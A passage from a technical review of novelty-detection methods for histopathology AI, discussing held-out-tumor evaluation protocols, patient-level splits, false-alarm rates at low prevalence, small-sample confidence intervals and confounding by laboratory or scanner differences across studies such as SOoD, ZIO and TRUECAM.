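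The share of flags that are false alarms depends mostly on how rare unseen tissue is. At one threshold, TRUECAM flagged 92.9% of the patients with unseen tissue, and 95% of the patients it flagged had unseen tissue. But the test had 631 of these patients and only 189 with familiar tissue, which implies that it flagged about 16% of the familiar group. In a laboratory where 10 patients in 1,000 have unseen tissue, the same threshold would flag about 171 patients, including 9 of the 10. The stricter threshold that caught 99% in the test would flag about 396.

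If pathologists read every slide anyway, a false alarm takes some of their attention and the time the software would have saved. If the laboratory wants to report some slides automatically, each false alarm adds a full reading. Withheld cases can also be harder than average. Among the CPTAC patients for whom Dolezal and colleagues' system made low-confidence predictions, the best AUROC for telling the two lung cancers apart was only 0.75. If false alarms are frequent, pathologists could also start dismissing the real ones. Zhang and colleagues haven't measured any of these effects, because they didn't test TRUECAM with pathologists handling the cases it withheld.

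One proposal is to use the pathologists' diagnoses of flagged slides to retrain the system and recalibrate its prediction sets, so that it gradually covers more tissue. A laboratory that did this would also need to add ordinary slides to the calibration set, because a set of only flagged slides would not be exchangeable with routine ones and the stated error rate would no longer be justified.

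## Testing a detector with tumor types held out of training

Developers can simulate an unknown disease by leaving a known one out of the data used to build the classifier and detector, then checking whether the detector flags it.

One reviewer of the benchmark by Oh and colleagues thought that holding out tumor types was closer to a test of generalization. Oh and colleagues replied in print that a model trained to tell cats from dogs can't generalize to birds, because neither label fits. This argument works only if the researchers remove the diagnosis completely from training.

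### The held-out-class protocol

1. Choose the classifier's task and list its familiar diagnoses.
2. Remove every slide with a held-out diagnosis from training and tuning.
3. Split the familiar slides by patient into groups for training, setting the threshold and testing.
4. Rotate the held-out diagnoses, training a new classifier for each round.
5. Repeat each round with several random seeds.
6. In every run, fix the threshold on familiar slides before scoring any held-out slide.

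Without a list of familiar diagnoses, researchers could decide after seeing the results which tissue counted as unseen. For example, the adenocarcinomas from other organs in the lung-cancer study by Dolezal and colleagues could count as either familiar or unseen.

Some diagnoses also have no sharp boundary. High-grade adenomas, for example, are precancerous growths that gradually merge into low-grade ones. Dippel and colleagues wanted their colon detector to flag high-grade adenomas, so in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* they left low-grade adenomas out of training, although these made up 321 of the 1,012 common colon slides.

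Held-out tissue can influence tuning even if no network trains on it. Suppose ten detectors each have a true AUROC of 0.80, and chance typically moves each measured value by 0.06. A developer who tests all ten on the held-out tumor type and reports only the best result would report about 0.89 on average if the measurement errors were independent. These errors tend to be correlated when detectors are tested on the same slides, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

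Outlier exposure can cause a more direct leak because it trains the detector on stand-ins for unseen tissue. Dippel and colleagues used healthy and diseased stand-ins, including 204 breast and 401 lung slides. Their unusual stomach slides included five metastases from breast cancer and one from lung cancer. If any stand-ins showed those cancers, the detector had already learned to flag them. Kahya and colleagues avoided this in their benchmark by using 516 kidney-cancer slides as stand-ins and keeping them out of every test.

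Splitting by patient matters because one patient often supplies many images. *Hierarchical Generalized Category Discovery for Brain Tumor Classification in Digital Pathology* (2025) uses a collection of 1,348 slides from 307 patients, with more than 900 patches per patient. If researchers randomly assigned 80% of such slides to training, then for any test slide from a patient with four slides, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the other three was in training.

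If test slides of familiar tumor types came from patients who were also in the training set, their novelty scores would be too low. The scores of held-out tumors would not drop, so the AUROC would be too high. A threshold set on those familiar slides would also be too low, and ordinary tumors from new patients would cause more false alarms than expected.

Oh and colleagues describe a 4:1 split of their familiar breast images without mentioning patients. Dolezal and colleagues trained on a collection with one slide per patient. One of their outside test collections had 1,306 slides from 416 patients, so they combined each patient's slides into one prediction.

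Rotating the held-out classes guards against testing only on tissue that is easy to detect. Working with colorectal patches, Oh and colleagues held out fat, lymphocytes and normal bowel lining in one round, and muscle, debris and tumor in another. They expected fat to be easy to detect, but muscle to be hard because it has the same fibrous structure as the connective tissue around tumors, which remained in the training set. They report only averages across rounds, which can hide a failure in one round. For example, if three rounds gave AUROCs of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.69, the average would be 0.87.

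Each round of the rotation also produces a different classifier, and a hospital would probably use none of them, because the final version would be trained on every available diagnosis. Rotation therefore tests the method of building detectors more than the final detector.

Repeating a round with different seeds shows how much the result depends on chance during training. Oh and colleagues ran every round ten times, but a reviewer of their paper pointed out that they didn't report how much the runs varied. Extra seeds can't make up for a lack of patients, because ten runs on 20 tumors still test only 20 tumors.

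Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results makes a detector look better than it would be in use. In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) trained networks with dropout to distinguish follicular lymphoma from follicular hyperplasia, a benign condition that resembles it. They reached the best accuracy after removing the most uncertain 23% of cases when they set a separate uncertainty threshold for each diagnosis, and 36% when they used a single threshold. A hospital couldn't find those percentages without knowing which answers were wrong.

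FPR95 has a milder version of this problem. Researchers often calculate its threshold from the familiar test slides, which guarantees that the detector accepts 95% of them. With a threshold fixed earlier, the detector might accept 91% or 98%.

### How held-out tissue sets the difficulty

The same detector can look excellent or poor depending on which tissue researchers hold out. The table gives examples for a classifier of the two common lung cancers.

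| Held-out tissue | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor of another organ with a different growth pattern | Glioblastoma or melanoma | The cells and their arrangement both differ |
| Tumor of another organ with the same growth pattern | Adenocarcinoma of the breast, colon or pancreas | Its glands resemble those of lung adenocarcinoma |
| Rare tumor of the same organ | Small-cell lung carcinoma | The surrounding lung is familiar, and the tumor may be too |
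| Benign mimic | Inflamed or scarred lung | Harmless changes can look like cancer |

These categories are only a rough guide, like the division into near and far OOD. Kahya and colleagues' ZIO detector was much better at detecting benign lung mimics than rare lung cancers, perhaps because a tumor-free slide differs from a cancer slide in more ways than a slide with a different tumor does.

The brain-tumor test by Kahya and colleagues also shows how pooling results can hide hard cases. They used seven rare tumor types as the familiar classes and reported results for two groups of unseen tumors separately and for all 118 unseen types together. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other three because a pooled AUROC is an average over the unseen slides.

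| Unseen brain tumors | Slides | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphomas and related blood-cell disorders, 14 types | 142 | 0.970 | 15% |
| Meningiomas, 15 types | 507 | 0.970 | 16% |
| All 118 types | 2,132 | 0.926 | 28% |
| The other 89 types (calculated) | 1,483 | 0.906 | 33% |

The detector classified about a third of the remaining tumors as familiar, twice the share for either lymphomas or meningiomas. Testing only those two groups would have made the detector look much better.

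Syrykh and colleagues trained networks on follicular lymphoma and its benign mimic, then tested them on unseen slides that included other small B-cell lymphomas. This comparison is particularly close because these lymphomas arise from the same broad family of immune cells. Uncertainty tended to be higher on the unseen slides, but the researchers showed this by plotting the two distributions, so a laboratory can't tell from the result how many lymphomas a chosen threshold would catch.

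The most relevant tissue to hold out is whatever a laboratory is likely to receive. Dippel and colleagues found that the ten most common findings made up about 90% of routine stomach and colon biopsies, and 56 other diagnoses made up the rest. Testing a detector for these biopsies on rare stomach tumors is more useful than testing it on brain tumors, even if many brain slides are available.

### Tissue seen in pretraining

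A foundation model used to build a lung-cancer classifier may already have been trained on images of thousands of breast cancers. Breast cancer is still unseen tissue for the classifier because none of the classifier's labels fits it, even though the model learned its representations partly from breast cancer.

Pretraining on the held-out tumor types probably makes the test easier for distance scores. A model that learned during pretraining to separate breast cancer from lung cancer can place them far apart, even if the classifier's developers never used a breast slide. It might place a rare disease absent from pretraining anywhere, including among the lung cancers. For a diffusion model or autoencoder, exposure would usually make the test harder, because the model could learn to reconstruct the held-out tumor.

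The kind of overlap between the pretraining data and the test tissue also matters. Pretraining might include the test slides, other slides of the same disease, or slides paired with reports that name the disease. The first is the most serious problem, and researchers can avoid it by testing on a collection that wasn't used in pretraining. The other two are harder to avoid with common cancers.

Oh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from tests of ViM on held-out breast lesions, using the same type of transformer each time.

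| Pretraining | Accuracy on familiar lesions | AUROC on held-out lesions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0.605 |
| ImageNet photographs | 95% | 0.790 |
| BiomedCLIP, biomedical images and text | 95% | 0.808 |
| QuiltNet, about a million pairs of H&E images and text | 60% | 0.661 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on pathology images, and Oh and colleagues describe BiomedCLIP's training data as containing no H&E. Both still detected held-out lesions much better than QuiltNet did. A network can therefore detect lesions reasonably well without training on pathology images, and such training doesn't ensure reasonable detection. However, the networks differed in too many other ways for this comparison to measure the effect of training on a particular tumor.

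A cleaner experiment would pretrain the same network twice, with and without the held-out tumor. That would take a lot of computation for a large foundation model, but Oh and colleagues also pretrained smaller networks on about 272,000 labeled patches from 32 cancer types. That pretraining took less than a few hours on one graphics processor, so repeating it without breast cancer looks feasible.

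Until someone does this, I would treat results on common cancers as evidence about diseases that were probably in the foundation model's training data. These results are still useful, because a hospital using the same model would get the same benefit, but they are weaker evidence about a tumor that appears only once or twice even in a large archive.

### Slides that mix normal tissue and unseen tumor

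A slide with an unseen tumor type usually contains normal tissue too, so only some of its patches should be labeled "unseen", even though the slide as a whole should be.

Suppose the tumor fills 20% of the patches. A perfect patch detector scores all of these above every familiar patch, while the normal patches score the same as normal tissue elsewhere. With correct patch labels, its AUROC is 1. If every patch inherits the slide's label, the AUROC falls to

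$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

The same detector now loses points for recognizing normal tissue. Testers can avoid this by outlining the tumor or by scoring only whole slides.

Dippel and colleagues drew detailed outlines on all 200 of their unusual slides, separating the tissue that defined the diagnosis from other abnormal areas, such as inflammation beside a tumor, and from artifacts such as blur and pen marks. This let them check whether a slide's high score came from the diagnostic tissue or from something else on the slide.

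The patch AUROC for colon was 0.905 for diagnostic tissue and 0.809 for artifacts. For stomach, it was 0.914 and 0.756. Artifacts scored lower than disease, but an AUROC of 0.809 means that they still usually scored higher than familiar tissue. Dippel and colleagues concluded that artifacts had no major influence on their results, but the slide score averaged the highest-scoring 10% of patches, so artifacts could have contributed to some of the alarms. Recalculating the slide scores without the outlined artifacts would show whether they did.

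Large lesions also dominate patch-level results. A tumor with 5,000 patches counts as much as 100 tumors with 50 patches each, although a small tumor may matter as much to the patient. Testers can give every patient equal weight, or report how many lesions the detector found at all.

Research collections often contain few slides with small lesions. Kahya and colleagues note that their cancer samples usually came from the tumor itself, with little or no healthy tissue. The tumor's origin is harder to recognize without normal breast or colon tissue beside it, but the tumor is easier to detect because little familiar tissue dilutes its effect on a whole-slide score.

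### How a high AUROC can hide a poor alarm

If 1% of a laboratory's 10,000 slides show unseen tissue, a detector with a threshold that flags 75% of unseen slides and 5% of familiar ones will flag 75 of the 100 unseen slides and 495 of the 9,900 familiar slides. Only 13% of the flagged slides will therefore show unseen tissue.

In general, if a share *π* of slides is unseen, the detector catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of familiar slides, the share of alarms that are right is

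$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

| Unseen slides | True alarms per 10,000 slides | False alarms per 10,000 slides | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 750 | 450 | 62.5% |
| 1% | 75 | 495 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 7.5 | 499.5 | 1.5% |

If the scores for familiar and unseen tissue follow bell curves with equal spread, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.95. The AUROC is the same in all three rows because it doesn't depend on how common unseen tissue is.

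A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more unseen slides. To cut false alarms from 495 to 75, it would have to accept 99.2% of familiar slides. With the same bell curves, it would then catch only 46 of the 100 unseen slides, and more than 60% of its alarms would still be false.

The colon detector by Dippel and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.91, but at a threshold that caught 95% of unusual slides, it also flagged 62% of common ones. If 10% of biopsies were unusual, about one in seven flagged slides would be unusual. For stomach, the AUROC was only modestly higher, at 0.95, but the false-alarm rate at the same detection rate was 27%, less than half the rate for colon.

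AUROC can also hide complete failure on one type of tumor. Suppose five unseen tumor types are equally common in the test set. A detector that scores four of them above every familiar slide but does no better than chance on the fifth still has an overall AUROC of 0.90.

Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common unseen tissue is in the test set. That proportion may be very different from a hospital's. ZIO's text-only version had almost the same AUROC on two sets of pancreatic cancers, 0.910 and 0.905, but its precision-recall area for detecting them was 0.859 on the first set and 0.618 on the second. This is probably mainly because the first set had 556 pancreatic slides and the second only 209, while both tests used the same familiar slides.

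### What 20 cases can establish

Suppose a detector catches 15 of 20 held-out tumors. The observed detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 91%. In the laboratory with 100 unseen slides, the detector could miss between 9 and 49 of them.

| Held-out cases caught | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 3–100% |
| 7 of 7 | 59–100% |
| 15 of 20 | 51–91% |
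| 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| 150 of 200 | 68–81% |

These intervals assume that every case comes from a different patient. Twenty slides from five patients provide much less information than twenty slides from twenty patients, even if the five patients' slides are divided into thousands of patches.

AUROC has the same limitation. With 20 unseen and 1,000 familiar cases, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06, which gives an interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92. Testing 10,000 familiar cases instead would barely narrow the interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 20 unseen cases.

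Large samples of rare tumors are hard to collect. Dippel and colleagues found 126 of their unusual slides in routine work from 2020 and 2021, and took another 74 from archives going back to 2000. They still had only seven marginal zone lymphomas of the stomach, so even if a detector caught all seven, its true detection rate could plausibly be 60%.

Combining diagnoses gives a narrower interval, but for the group as a whole rather than for each diagnosis. Of the 31 colon slides with cancer, 23 showed colorectal adenocarcinoma, so the group result mostly reflects that diagnosis. It is weak evidence of how well the detector works on the two melanoma metastases or the single sarcoma.

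Dippel and colleagues expect their detector to be reliable for any cancer in stomach or colon samples, including types they didn't test. The evidence for that claim depends on the number of tumor types tested as well as the number of slides. Even if the detector had caught all 19 types of stomach cancer, the confidence interval for the share of types it can detect would extend down to 82%. That calculation also assumes that the next cancer type is a random draw from the same population as the tested ones, which is doubtful for the rarest cancers.

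### Reading a published result

The most useful result is a table with one row for each held-out diagnosis, giving the number of patients and how many the detector flagged at a threshold fixed in advance. The table also needs the false-alarm rate on slides of familiar tumor types from new patients. Readers can then estimate the number of true and false alarms in their own laboratories, where unseen tissue may be much rarer than in the test.

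The methods section should list any use of the held-out tissue, including in pretraining, as a stand-in for unseen tissue, in early stopping or in choosing the score. It should also say whether the data were split by patient, and whether the reported variation is across patients or only across random seeds. If a paper omits these details, I think its AUROC is probably an overestimate, and I would first check its results for the diagnosis that most resembles a class in the training set.

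## Testing whether a detector tells new tissue from a new laboratory

Tumors held out of training show whether a detector flags unseen tissue. Testers also need familiar tissue from a laboratory that supplied no training slides, so they can tell whether the detector is reacting to the tissue or to the laboratory. Combining familiar and unseen tissue with familiar and new laboratories gives four groups of slides.

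The table shows an invented example in which each group's novelty scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An unseen tumor raises a slide's score by 1 on average, and the new laboratory raises it by 1.5. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar tissue from the familiar laboratory.

| | Familiar laboratory | New laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tissue | Average 0, 5% flagged | Average 1.5, 44% flagged |
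| Unseen tumor | Average 1, 26% flagged | Average 2.5, 80% flagged |

The decisive comparison is between unseen and familiar tissue within the new laboratory, because the stain and scanner are then the same for both. For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{unseen}}-\mu_{\text{familiar}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where *μ* is a group's average score and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Here the averages differ by 1, so the AUROC is 0.76.

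That figure would be the same if the new laboratory raised every score by 10 instead of 1.5. Testers therefore also need to count how many of the new laboratory's slides of familiar tissue the detector flags at its original threshold. In the example it flags 44% of them, so it would be useless there without a new threshold.

The false-alarm count is easy to obtain because any laboratory has plenty of ordinary slides. If a detector flags 5 of 100 slides, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2–11%. If it flags 30, the interval is 21–40%. Suitable slides are already used in studies of how classifiers perform at new hospitals, such as *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* (Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues, 2022), which covers breast metastases. Unseen tumors from the new laboratory are much harder to collect.

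### When unseen tumors come from another source

Many tests compare unseen tumors from one source with familiar tissue from another. In the example, the unseen tumors then have an average score of 2.5 and the familiar tissue an average of 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC within either laboratory is only 0.76, so the rest comes from the stain and scanner. If the unseen tumors come from the familiar laboratory and the familiar tissue from the new one, the AUROC falls to 0.36, and the same detector looks worse than chance.

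Classifiers have the same problem. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a 2026 review, warns that models can learn features of an institution instead of a disease, especially when technical characteristics correlate with the labels. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) compares these institutional features with the rulers and surgical markings that mislead models of skin photographs. A novelty detector can be misled in this way even without learning a false association during training, if every unseen tumor in the test collection is also stained differently from the familiar tissue.

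If testers have no slides of familiar tissue from the new laboratory, its slides with unseen tumors may still contain some. For example, a lymph node with an unseen metastasis often also contains normal lymph node tissue. If a pathologist outlines both regions, testers can compare patches from the two under the same stain and scanner. This control removes most of the difference between laboratories, but it isn't perfect because normal tissue beside a tumor can be inflamed or compressed.

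The next table shows which groups several of the studies described earlier used in their novelty or uncertainty tests.

| Study | Familiar tissue, familiar source | Familiar tissue, new source | Unseen tissue, familiar source | Unseen tissue, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Yes | Simulated only | Yes | No |
| Pocevičiūtė and colleagues (2022) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thagaard and colleagues | No | Yes | No | From a different hospital |
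| Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kahya and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *SOoD* | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dippel and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Thagaard and colleagues took their familiar slides from a hospital that supplied none of the training slides, so an unfamiliar laboratory could raise the scores of familiar tissue too. This is only a partial control, because the squamous carcinomas came from a different hospital.

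Dippel and colleagues had data from all four groups. Their AUROCs within Munich are enough to answer the decisive question for their stomach and colon detectors, but the earlier doubt about using a Berlin threshold in Munich remains.

A stronger design would scan the same slides on two scanners. The patients and tissue would be identical, so testers could count the slides whose flag changed with the scanner. The slides described in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* would suit this design because they include eight cases of each of 14 diagnoses, all scanned on three machines. Researchers could train on images from one scanner, leaving out a few diagnoses, and test on images from the other two. Eight cases per diagnosis is too few to estimate detection rates precisely, but the scanner comparison could use all 112 cases.

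*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical-imaging benchmarks for OOD detection, divides another 503 H&E slides into ten domains. When a diagnosis occurs in several domains, testers could report the false-alarm rate on familiar tissue for each domain.

### Unseen colorectal tissue in a new collection

In *SOoD*, Bozorgtabar, Vray and colleagues (2021) built a detector to find unseen colorectal tissue even when the images come from a new source. They used two public collections of H&E patches, Kather-19 as the original source and Kather-16 as the new one. Seven kinds of tissue, including tumor, fat and lymphocytes, occur in both. The unseen tissue was complex stroma (connective tissue with scattered tumor or immune cells), which only Kather-16 has a label for.

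The detector works in four steps:

1. A translation network redraws Kather-19 patches in the visual style of Kather-16.
2. A ResNet-18 learns to assign a patch, a heavily altered copy and the redrawn copy to the same one of 16 clusters. This requires no tissue labels.
3. The researchers run the network on 3,500 unlabeled Kather-16 patches and select those with low entropy. They then train it to assign these patches to clusters more confidently, a step called self-training.
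4. To score a new patch, the software finds the ten most similar Kather-16 training patches and averages their cosine similarities. A low average means a novel patch.

In symbols, with *v* for the new patch's representation and *v*₁ to *v*₁₀ for its closest matches, the score is

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{v^\top v_m}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert v_m\rVert}$$

before the researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

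They tested the detector on 879 Kather-16 patches, 438 of complex stroma and 63 of each familiar tissue type. The AUROC was 0.928. Because the patches of familiar and unseen tissue all came from the same new source, a difference between collections couldn't have inflated this result. The test was also fairly hard because ordinary stroma was a familiar class.

Bozorgtabar and colleagues also trained three existing methods on different mixtures of the two collections. The figures are AUROCs for detecting complex stroma in Kather-16.

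| Training images | SimCLR | SwAV, before self-training | CDMSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kather-19 only | 0.728 | 0.707 | 0.729 |
| Kather-16 only | 0.871 | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| Both | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.693 |

All three improved greatly with images from the new source, although the Kather-16 training set was less than half the size of the other. Much of SOoD's advantage over detectors built at the original source may therefore come from its access to local images. Its lead over the best existing method trained on both collections, CSI at 0.896, was much smaller. (The comparison with SwAV is unclear, because the paper gives 0.676 in one place and 0.857 in another for what appears to be the same setup.)

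One of their comparisons bears directly on the choice of score. It applies three scores to the same SOoD network, before and after self-training.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.688 | 0.837 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.791 | 0.924 |
| Similarity to the closest images | 0.884 | 0.928 |

Both distance scores detected the unseen tissue better than softmax did under the new stain and scanner. After self-training, Mahalanobis distance was nearly as good as the paper's own score. The researchers didn't test an ensemble, so the comparison supports using distance rather than a single network's confidence, but it doesn't show whether distance is better than disagreement between networks.

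A hospital would find it hard to reproduce these conditions. The 3,500 local patches were unlabeled during training, but someone had already removed the unseen class, complex stroma. The score is based on ten neighbors, so if the reference images included ten similar patches of complex stroma, later ones could look familiar. According to a footnote, the researchers also chose the entropy cutoff for self-training from the distribution of unknown samples, so the tuning used information about the unseen tissue.

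The paper gives no false-alarm rate on familiar tissue. Its introduction warns that a detector may mistake a known tissue in a new style for an unseen one, but an AUROC can't show how often this detector would do so at a fixed threshold.

### Which consortium the tumors came from

Kahya and colleagues report that ZIO, their detector based on text and example slides, generalizes to outside cohorts. Their familiar lung cancers came from the CPTAC consortium, and their unseen cancers came from CPTAC, TCGA and PLCO. If a change of source made slides look novel, unseen cancers from TCGA and PLCO should be easier to detect than the same types of cancer from CPTAC.

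| Unseen cancer | CPTAC | TCGA | PLCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, whole-slide version | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| Colon, whole-slide version | 0.987 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| Glioblastoma, whole-slide version | 0.989 | 0.991 | – |
| Pancreas, whole-slide version | 0.966 | 0.972 | – |
| Breast, patch version | 0.866 | 0.901 | 0.964 |
| Colon, patch version | 0.812 | 0.917 | 0.963 |
| Glioblastoma, patch version | 0.994 | 0.987 | – |
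| Pancreas, patch version | 0.965 | 0.888 | – |

For the whole-slide version, the AUROC for breast cancer was about 0.95 whether or not the slides came from the same consortium as the lung cancers. This is good evidence against a large inflation of the AUROC, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Each consortium also collects slides from many hospitals, so two cancers in CPTAC may come from different laboratories.

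Comparing image and text prototypes offers another check, because an image prototype made from a CPTAC slide could carry some of that consortium's appearance and a text prototype can't. With image prototypes alone, the AUROC for pancreatic cancer rose from 0.940 in CPTAC to 0.963 in TCGA. With text prototypes alone, it fell from 0.910 to 0.905. Breast cancer showed a similar but smaller difference. These differences could easily be chance, because the choice of example slide changed the image results by several points.

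The patch version gave less reassuring results, because breast and colon cancers were much easier to detect when they came from outside CPTAC. At the threshold that kept 95% of the lung cancers, the detector accepted 80% of colon cancers from CPTAC but only 19% of those from PLCO. Pancreatic cancers were harder to detect when they came from outside CPTAC, so leaving CPTAC does not make every cancer easier to detect.

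Older scores varied even more between the two sets of pancreatic cancers.

| Detector | CPTAC, patch version | TCGA, patch version | CPTAC, whole-slide version | TCGA, whole-slide version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.618 | 0.838 | 0.911 | 0.953 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.493 | 0.706 | 0.809 | 0.781 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.801 | 0.874 | 0.892 |
| Softmax | 0.644 | 0.485 | 0.809 | 0.807 |

In the patch version, the two pure distance scores rose by more than 0.2 when the tumors came from TCGA, while softmax fell by 0.16. The rise is consistent with the distances responding to the source as well as the tumor. But the two sets contain different patients, and TCGA's pancreatic cancers may also look less like lung cancer.

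Scoring TCGA slides of the same lung cancers would show whether the detector is responding to the source of the slides or to the pancreatic tumors themselves. If the TCGA lung slides also scored as novel, the source would be responsible. If they scored like CPTAC's lung cancers, the pancreatic tumors would account for the difference. Kahya and colleagues had suitable slides, with 1,051 of the two common lung cancers from TCGA and 623 from PLCO, but they don't report testing whether a detector built on CPTAC scores them as familiar.

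ZIO's stable AUROC therefore supports half of the claim about outside cohorts, that unseen tumors remain detectable when they come from elsewhere, at least in the whole-slide version. The results don't show how many ordinary lung cancers from another hospital the detector would flag, but this would be easy to test because the code and slide collections are public.

The evaluation of TRUECAM, the lung-cancer system described earlier, comes closer to answering this question. Zhang and colleagues trained the system on TCGA and tested it on CPTAC, which has the same tumor types but comes from a different source. They plot the classifier's accuracy on the CPTAC cases the detector doesn't flag against the detector's false-positive rate. A hospital would also want to know what share of CPTAC patients the detector flags at a threshold fixed on TCGA.

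Kahya and colleagues are more pessimistic about earlier detectors, citing a 2025 paper by Pocevičiūtė, Ding and colleagues as evidence that existing methods don't generalize well to external cohorts. That paper, *Out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, compared foundation models with reconstruction-based methods. A detector that generalizes poorly may not reliably score unseen tissue as more unusual than familiar tissue at a new hospital, or it may rank the two well but flag too much familiar tissue. Changing the threshold can fix only the second problem.

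### How a new scanner swamps the alarms

The laboratory described earlier had 10,000 slides, 100 of which showed unseen tissue. The detector caught 75 of these and raised 495 false alarms. If a new scanner increased the false-alarm rate on familiar slides from 5% to 30%, the detector would raise 2,970 false alarms while catching the same 75 slides. Only about one in 41 flagged slides would show unseen tissue.

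The scanner would probably raise the scores of unseen slides too. If it added the same amount to every score, the detector would catch about 96 of the 100 unseen cases, but 97% of its alarms would still be false. With the bell curves from that example, the AUROC within the laboratory would stay at 0.95.

A scanner can also make slides look more ordinary. If the scanner lowered every score enough to cut false alarms from 5% to 1%, the detector would catch only about 50 unseen cases instead of 75. A low false-alarm rate at a new laboratory is therefore reassuring only if the detector still catches unseen tissue there.

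### Training on more laboratories

The most direct remedy is to show the detector more harmless variation. Developers of pathology foundation models already do this to some extent by pretraining them on slides from many hospitals. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) describes as an open question how much of the gap between centers a better representation from these models closes by itself, and cites an independent benchmark in which performance still varied appreciably from site to site.

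*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) tested foundation-model features on three pathology datasets and found that performance still dropped on outside data.

As the two-axis example showed, more varied training slides can also make an unseen tumor look familiar. In the worst case, the tumor's Mahalanobis distance along the stain axis falls to zero. If two laboratories lie at 0 and 3 on that axis, each with a spread of 0.3, the combined class mean is 1.5. A tumor whose dark nuclei also place it at 1.5 is then at distance zero, although its distance from the first laboratory alone would have been 5.

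Nearest-neighbor distance would still flag this tumor, but it could miss one whose representation overlaps with the second laboratory's ordinary slides.

The *SOoD* experiments suggest this risk is real. Adding Kather-19 images to the Kather-16 training set improved SimCLR slightly but made SwAV and CDMSAD clearly worse. The cause isn't clear, since extra images also change what a network learns. Still, adding a source can make unseen tissue harder to find, so developers should repeat the held-out tumor test after each addition.

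### Stain normalization and augmentation

Stain normalization adjusts the colors of new slides to match a reference. Augmentation varies the colors of training images so the network learns to rely less on color. Both reduce the effect of a new stain, but normalization can also remove differences that come from the tissue.

Suppose software scales every slide to an average hematoxylin intensity of 0.40. A new laboratory stains 25% more strongly, so its ordinary lymph nodes average 0.50, and multiplying by 0.8 corrects them. A node packed with lymphoma might average 0.50 even with the original stain, because it contains more nuclei. The same correction would lower that average to 0.40 and remove a real sign of disease.

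Estimating one correction for the whole laboratory would avoid this. The lymphoma would average 0.625 with the stronger stain, and multiplying by 0.8 would return it to 0.50. Estimating the correction requires a collection of ordinary slides from the laboratory, and it will be wrong if the laboratory's stain varies from day to day.

In *SOoD*, augmentation made complex stroma easier to detect by teaching the detector to ignore the difference in style. The final AUROC was 0.928 with the redrawn copies, 0.886 when ordinary random color changes replaced them, and 0.859 when they were left out. But redrawing requires images from the new source, so developers can't prepare it for a hospital whose images they don't have.

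Dippel and colleagues' results also suggest that altering an image's colors needn't hide disease. Averaging scores over color-altered copies of each image improved their stomach detector's results in Munich and made almost no difference in Berlin. If averaging had blurred the distinction between common and unusual tissue, the Berlin results should have worsened.

Scanners differ in sharpness and fine texture as well as color. Neither study can rule out that strong color changes make it harder to detect a tumor that differs from familiar tissue mainly in how it takes up the stain. Developers who use such changes should include a tumor of this kind among their held-out cases.

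### Removing the laboratory from representations

Developers can also leave the images alone and correct their representations. If *v* is a direction of length 1 that separates two laboratories, they can remove it from a representation *h*:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

This makes the two laboratories look alike along *v*, but it also removes any information about tissue in that direction. If an unseen tumor lies 2 away from familiar tissue along *v* and 1.5 away along another axis, its total distance falls from 2.5 to 1.5. A tumor that differs only along *v* can no longer be distinguished from familiar tissue.

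De Jong and colleagues doubt that developers can cleanly remove the differences between hospitals. Unseen tissue makes this even harder, because developers can only check which features help to distinguish the diagnoses in their data. A feature that looks irrelevant to breast metastasis could be the one that identifies lymphoma, if lymphoma is missing from that data.

Subtracting each laboratory's average representation has a similar weakness, because it can remove differences between patients as well as differences in staining. Suppose 30% of the lymph nodes at a hospital that specializes in blood cancers show lymphoma, which lies 1.5 from the center of familiar tissue, while the ordinary nodes lie at the center. The lymphomas move the hospital's average by 0.45. After the subtraction, they lie only 1.05 from the center, and the ordinary nodes lie 0.45 away in the opposite direction.

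Low-rank adaptation, the method named in the title of the paper by Bøe and colleagues, is a more selective form of further training. It keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the correction might be the product of two narrow matrices with 16,000 numbers in total, instead of a million new weights. This limits how much the model can change, but the training data still determines which differences it learns to ignore.

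Filiot and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can raise the PathoROB robustness index. That index, from *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, covers only familiar tissues, so a model could score perfectly while placing lymphoma among normal lymph nodes. For novelty detection, developers need to measure held-out AUROC as well as the robustness index, before and after fine-tuning.

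### Local slides and a local threshold

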